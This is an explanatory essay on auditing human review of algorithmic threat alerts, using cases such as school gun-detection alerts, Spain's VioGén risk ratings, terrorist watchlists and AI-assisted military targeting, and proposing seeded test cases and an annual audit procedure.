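Suppose 12 people besides the reviewers receive each alert sent to the hypothetical board, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on it after the board rejects it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 1.2%. The board correctly rejects 352 false alerts a year, so this would lead to about four wrongful actions a year. With two extra recipients instead of 12, there would be fewer than one.

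Most threat boards have no reason to send unreviewed alerts to anyone else, because their cases can wait a week for a meeting. For alerts about guns in schools, one option is to send them only to the reviewers until they have decided, which at Kenwood would have delayed the other copies by two minutes and avoided the incident. Another is to send the principal the alert at once but allow only steps inside the school, such as keeping pupils indoors, until the reviewers answer. A mistake would then do much less harm. When Omnilert reported a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood, in 2025, pupils relocated and the police found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

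A cancellation should reach everyone who received the alert, and it should replace the alert. If the link in the principal's message had opened a page marked "cancelled" in place of the video, she could not have studied the image without seeing the decision. The police dispatch system should show the same status, so that an officer who takes a call about the alert can see that reviewers cancelled it. Similarly, the inspector general advised staff to use the Omnilert app, where everyone sees an alert in the same format, instead of relying on text messages. He also asked the district to review how many people receive alerts and to train senior staff and police twice a year.

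The district's own plan relied more on reminders. It told administrators to contact a safety or schools director directly if they had concerns, and the police promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. Reminders are worth giving, but the principal said she had already tried to reach the safety staff that evening. Calling helps only if someone answers, so the district needs a number that is staffed whenever the cameras are running. It also needs to keep training records. The district said it had trained administrators before switching Omnilert on, but investigators couldn't confirm this because it had no attendance logs.

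New evidence should be enough to reopen a cancelled alert, but another look at the same image should not be, unless the reviewers agree. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is right when there is only the original image but too strict as a general rule, because reviewers can be wrong. A principal who looks out of the window and sees a gun should call the police immediately, whatever the reviewers decided. Whoever reopens an alert should tell the reviewers and the police at the same time, so that officers on their way know about the earlier cancellation.

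### Appeals and corrections

OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban. This helps someone banned over a crime novel, but does little for someone the company has also reported to the police. That person may not know about the report, and a successful appeal to the company doesn't remove anything from a police file. The no-fly lists that Leyton-Brown mentions caused the same problem, because people who had done nothing wrong found it very hard to get off them.

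A board can set up its own appeal process, whatever legal rights a person has. Once it has finished with a case, it should tell the person that it acted, what it relied on and how to object. When this would warn a real plotter, the board may have to wait. It should then set a date for telling the person and require a named official to give a written reason for each postponement. People who did not take part in the original decision should hear the appeal and see the original messages or bookings as well as the board's summary.

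If the person wins, the correction has to reach every agency that received the alert. The board can send it to all of them only if it kept a list of recipients from the start. Each agency should confirm that it has deleted or corrected its entry, because a note about a "possible gunman" left in its records could lead an officer to draw a weapon at a traffic stop.

The hypothetical board acts against 142 people a year, 88 of them harmless. Even if all 142 appealed and each appeal took three hours, the work would fill only about a quarter of one full-time job. But an appeal comes too late to prevent some of the harm. A month after the Kenwood incident, the pupil who had held the crisps was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. For an armed response, the board should therefore put most of its effort into the check before officers leave, even if that check is only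 a phone call to the people who reviewed the alert.

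## Telling a working board from a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a reviewer whose approval does not depend on whether the alert is right. Such a reviewer can look much like a careful one, since both attend meetings, sign forms and approve cases. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight under the AI Act is effective. An auditor can start with the board's existing records but will need test cases with known answers for some questions.

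### Why the approval rate misleads

The auditor has to compare the board's approval rate, which is the easiest figure to count, with the share of alerts that are right. A board that approves 95% of its alerts would be doing well if 95% of them were right. In the hypothetical system, however, only 60 of the board's 500 cases are real threats, so a board that approved 95% would approve 475 cases, and at least 415 of those would be false alerts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends this comparison and concludes that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing.

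A believable approval rate is also weak evidence that a board is working. The hypothetical board approves 142 cases, or 28%, of which 54 involve real threats and 88 involve harmless people. A board that picked 142 cases at random would have the same approval rate, but its approvals would include about 17 real threats and 125 harmless people. To tell the two boards apart, someone has to find out what happened in the approved cases and in a random sample of the rejected ones.

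Rejecting many alerts doesn't prove that oversight is good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so an auditor also has to read individual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats frequent correction as a warning sign. According to its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), an institution shouldn't use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly until it has fixed the problem.

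That rule is too strict for rare threats, because even a useful system sends the board far more false alerts than real ones. It makes more sense when many rejections have the same cause. If 200 of the board's 358 rejected cases concern people who share a name with a suspect, engineers should fix the name matching instead of leaving the board to reject these alerts every week.

### Other signs in the records

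Voting times are most useful when the auditor looks at how they vary from case to case. An average of 18 minutes could mean that every case took 18 minutes, or that half took 35 minutes and the rest took one minute.

A log of which documents each member opened may be more informative, because a member who never opened the original messages can't have checked the summary against them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on checking short AI-drafted briefs, some of which contained a wrong figure. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the error, the error was corrected. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. This was a small, artificial task, and a threat file rarely has one line that settles the matter.

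*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system. If the form requires a reason only for rejecting an alert, approving is quicker. To check whether the reasons are specific to their cases, an auditor can separate ten of them from their case files and ask a colleague to match them up again. This would be difficult with a reason like "concerning travel pattern", which could fit all ten files.

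If the board never asked for more evidence in 500 cases, either every file was complete or members voted on whatever they had. The auditor can check by looking for obvious gaps in the files, such as an agency that had not yet searched its records. The auditor also needs to check whether the board waited for the evidence it requested. If it asked for evidence in 50 cases but voted before the evidence arrived in 45 of them, it gained little by asking.

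Some disagreement is normal. In the earlier example of five agencies with independent errors, all five would vote the same way in only about 110 of the 500 cases. Real agencies would agree more often, because they read the same file and some cases are obvious. But if they agreed in 490 cases, the auditor should check whether they voted before hearing each other's views.

The auditor should also look at how often the board reversed a decision after an appeal or new evidence. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the board decides well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences, and someone flagged in secret can't object. The auditor can try to file an appeal to see whether the procedure works, and check that someone new reconsiders the case.

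EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, including both approvals and rejections. For the hypothetical board, that would be about 14 approvals and 36 rejections. If one approval in 20 rested on an obvious mistake, a sample of 14 would include none of them about half the time. Reading all 142 approvals, at half an hour each, would take 71 hours, or about two working weeks, which seems reasonable when approvals lead to searches and arrests.

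Members who know what the auditor counts can leave files open longer, write longer reasons and reject a few more cases without reviewing them more carefully. Records are therefore more reliable evidence that a board is bad than that it is good.

### VioGén

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. An officer interviews her and answers 35 yes-or-no questions, then the program rates her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls, while those at extreme risk get 24-hour police protection. Officers keep the program's rating in about 95% of cases, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*.

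The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). That study predates a 2019 revision of the program, which added a separate calculation for the risk of a deadly attack and nearly doubled the number of high ratings. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

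Unlike a threat board, police using VioGén meet every woman who reports an attack, including those the program rates as low risk, and can raise her rating. So the 5% of ratings that officers changed were presumably increases, made to protect women whose danger the program had underestimated.

Whether 5% is too few depends on how many ratings were too low. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again. These two ratings cover 83% of active cases, so very roughly 7% to 12% of all the women were harmed again despite being rated at little risk. That is more than 5%, but officers did not know in advance which women would be harmed.

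A fairer test would compare women whose ratings officers raised with women who had the same original rating and kept it. If officers raised the right ratings, more of the women in the first group should have been in danger. But the extra protection may have prevented attacks on them. Police data usually leave out such interventions, so a woman whom the police protected successfully can look as if she was never at much risk, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). A threat board has the same difficulty when police visit a man and he never attacks anyone, since the alert may have been false or the visit may have worked.

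*The New York Times* also examined judicial reports, mostly from 2010 to 2022, on 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk, so a low rating did not mean a woman was safe. But the ratings were not necessarily useless. Among all the women rated, 83% had one of those two ratings, compared with 56% of those killed, which suggests that women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others.

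That comparison is rough because the 83% comes from active cases in 2024, but it still shows how hard killings are to predict. The Interior Ministry counted 247 killings among 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007. If the same percentages apply to those totals, about two in every 10,000 women with the two lowest ratings were killed, compared with about eight in every 10,000 with higher ratings.

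Predicting further assaults is easier because they are more common. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by VioGén's own team that found the program's AUC, a standard measure of prediction, was between 0.658 and 0.8. If researchers picked at random one woman who suffered further violence and one who did not, the program would have scored the first higher about 66% to 80% of the time.

The 55 deaths also don't show that officers were rubber-stamping, because judging that would require looking at what the officer could have known in each case. Lobna Hemid went to the police in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours told *The New York Times* that nobody had interviewed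 them. The interview in particular suggests that the officers gave the program incomplete information, which an approval rate would not reveal.

Other officials may also rely on the rating. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. An auditor shouldn't count the police and the court as two independent checks if both used the same rating.

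The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The objection is fair, but the ministry has the data to settle it and declined to disclose the ratings of all 247 women. The BBC reported in 2025 that nobody had independently audited the algorithm. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* tried to reconstruct the program's behaviour from interviews and public records after the ministry did not take up Eticas' offer of a free internal audit. The ministry's head of research dismissed the result because Eticas had not used VioGén's data.

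Spain announced an overhaul in January 2025. Under VioGén 2, the program can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information, and agencies can share it more easily, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The added information could well improve the ratings, but abolishing the lowest category achieves little if the same women now get a low rating and officers still accept it without checking. The BBC describes a woman named Lina who went to the police that same month and received a medium rating, which called for a follow-up within 30 days. A high rating would have called for one within a week. She died three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner.

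Eticas recommends that officers justify each score in writing. That would at least let an auditor see whether the officer had considered anything besides the score.

### Watchlists and passenger matches

The American terrorist watchlist has an even higher approval rate. Agencies nominate people, and the Terrorist Screening Center reviews the nominations. In the 2013 fiscal year it received 468,749 nominations and rejected about 1%, according to government figures from a lawsuit, which the Associated Press reported in 2014. The agencies may already have screened out weak cases, and the standard for listing someone is much lower than for convicting them. The 1% rejection rate could therefore reflect good nominations or careless review, and the only way to find out which is to have independent reviewers read a sample of the nominations.

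In the EU, by contrast, reviewers rejected about four in five passenger matches in 2019, according to European Commission figures. The legal journal eucrim reports that staff passed on data for a small share of passengers, which the Commission took as a sign that the system identifies high-risk passengers without burdening honest travellers.

The rejections show that staff don't approve everything, but many of the rejected matches may have been easy, such as two people with the same name and different dates of birth. A unit could reject all of those, pass on every remaining match without reading it, and still report that it had rejected four in five. An auditor should calculate the rejection rate separately for name matches and for matches to a suspicious travel pattern.

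### Approving military targets

Some of the shortest reported reviews took place during war. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Timestamps from the approval logs could show how long each examination took.

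The American military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, suggests targets from more than 150 data sources. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and can now process 5,000, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. The article also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the system had chosen each target.

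An auditor would want to know how often Maven was right. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figure may be out of date, and identifying a lorry isn't the same as choosing it as a target. But at that accuracy, about four in ten identifications would be wrong, and someone who accepted every one would miss all those errors.

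On 28 February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base, and the main targeting database still listed the site as military. Some analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff had expected Palantir's Maven software to point out outdated information. Palantir said that finding such errors was not its responsibility and there was no evidence its software was at fault.

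People disagree about how far AI was to blame for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a preliminary military assessment found the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, while other officials blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

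Blaming people does not improve the review. Targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image, and if Semafor is right, a reviewer could have read the whole file carefully and still approved the strike. An auditor should therefore note the age of the newest evidence in each file and whether anyone asked for something more recent.

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "humans make decisions". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing that September, where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The witnesses' concern is more useful to an auditor, because Hegseth's statement would be true even if people spent only two seconds on each decision.

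### Putting false alerts before the board

The most direct test is to place seeded false alerts among the board's real cases and count how many it approves. Inserting made-up threats where records enter the system mainly tests the software instead. Suppose the board approves six of 40 seeded false alerts over a year, or 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%. If it treats the 440 false alerts among its real cases the same way, it confirms between about 31 and 128 harmless people as threats each year.

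Forty cases are enough to identify a rubber stamp, since a board that approved 95% of everything would approve about 38 of them, but too few to tell a good board from a mediocre one. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 200 cases. At 18 minutes each, 200 cases would take 40% of the board's meeting time, compared with 8% for 40 cases.

The auditor also has to test the board on threats. If the board confirms 36 of 40 seeded threats, its estimated confirmation rate is 90%, with an interval of about 77% to 96%.

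The best false alerts reuse old cases that investigators later cleared, with new names and dates. Each agency will search its own records for the person, and finding nothing could reveal that the case is a test. The auditor therefore needs a contact in each agency who can supply prepared answers and intercept outside enquiries, such as a call to a fictional employer. Before the board sees a test case, the agencies must also block any action on it. The auditor should tell members it was a test as soon as they have voted.

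ICO's *Human review* suggests a variation it calls mystery shopping, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. For example, a member who provisionally rejects a harmless case could then see a falsely high score, and the auditor could count how often members switch to approval.

Airports have used a similar test for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they spotted the items, and managers use the results to find those who need help. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and these screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

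*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. The hit rate measures how well screeners find threats, whereas a board's main job is to reject false alerts. An agency that copied the airports too closely would test its board only on real threats, and a board that approved every alert would score 100%.

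### Unrealistic cases and other objections

Screeners sometimes recognise the projected images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a weapon lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag. Screeners who learn to look for flaws could get a high score and still miss a real bomb.

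Realistic preparation evidently matters, and a board would have even more clues than a screener that a case is a test. A fictional suspect may have too tidy a life, or the auditor's contacts may answer faster than the agencies usually do. After each meeting, members can mark the cases they thought were tests. If they recognise 20 of the 40 test cases and approve none of those, but approve six of the other 20, their error rate on the cases they took for real is 30%, twice the overall figure.

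The auditor can also compare the test results with the board's real votes. A board that confirms 90% of threats and 15% of false alerts in the test should confirm about 120 of its 500 real cases (0.90 × 60 + 0.15 × 440). If it confirms 300, the test cases are probably too easy or members are recognising them.

Inserted cases may also change how people judge the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested this in an experiment based on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. The alternative had one person read each image and use the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

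With blurred discs that imitated tumours, participants found more targets but also raised nearly three times as many false alarms. They became more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. An earlier round with letters gave only weak evidence of an improvement. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Most participants were students, but the researchers saw no reason to expect a better result from radiologists.

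This is a good reason not to replace a second reviewer with seeded cases in the hope of improving judgement, but a weaker objection to using a few seeded cases to measure it. Adding 40 false alerts to the board's 500 cases would lower the share of threats only from 12% to 11%. Adding 40 threats as well would raise it to 17%, which might make members more willing to approve. An agency could avoid this by testing the board on threats in a separate session, though members who know it is a test will probably take more care than usual.

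Some members may also resent an employer that tries to trick them. The agency should tell them in advance that it uses test cases, and use individual results for training before it considers removing anyone. It should not test members during an emergency, when a fictional case could delay a real one.

### An audit procedure

An agency can run this audit once a year and after any major change to the software.

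1. Before the audit, write down the highest acceptable approval rate for false alerts, the lowest acceptable confirmation rate for threats, and how many missed threats the agency will tolerate.
2. Have an outside auditor read every approved case and a random 50 rejected ones, checking times, reasons, requests for evidence, dissent and reversals.
3. Place 40 seeded false alerts among the year's real cases, and test the board on 40 old or made-up threats in a separate session.
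4. If the board does badly, repeat the test with new cases and twice as much time for each.
5. Compare the results with the estimate of missed threats from the discard sample, and send everything to someone who does not run the system or the board.

The table assumes that the agency will tolerate a board that approves up to 30% of false alerts.

| Result | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| The board approves 6 or fewer of the 40 false alerts and confirms enough threats | Keep the system running |
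| It approves 7 to 17 false alerts | Test another 40 and have a second panel check every arrest until the result is clear |
| It makes far fewer mistakes with more time, or cases wait too long | Add staff or meeting hours |
| It judges well, but the discard sample shows too many missed threats | Lower the cut-off and add enough staff for the extra cases |
| The lowest-ranked cases take up time but contain almost no threats | Raise the cut-off |
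| It approves 18 or more false alerts, or agencies act on alerts it rejected | Suspend action on the system's alerts until a new test shows that the problem is fixed |

If the board approves six of the 40, the whole 95% interval lies below 30%, and if it approves 18, the whole interval lies above 30%. A 30% limit is probably too lenient for arrests. The whole interval would fall below a 10% limit only if the board approved none of the 40.

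Suspending the system could also mean missing real threats, since the hypothetical board confirms about one a week. An agency could stop searches and arrests first and continue to offer support from health or social workers. The ICO recommends having a manual fallback and agreeing in advance how long it can replace the system. For a threat board, that means deciding before the audit which staff will follow up leads from informants, the public and other sources during a suspension.
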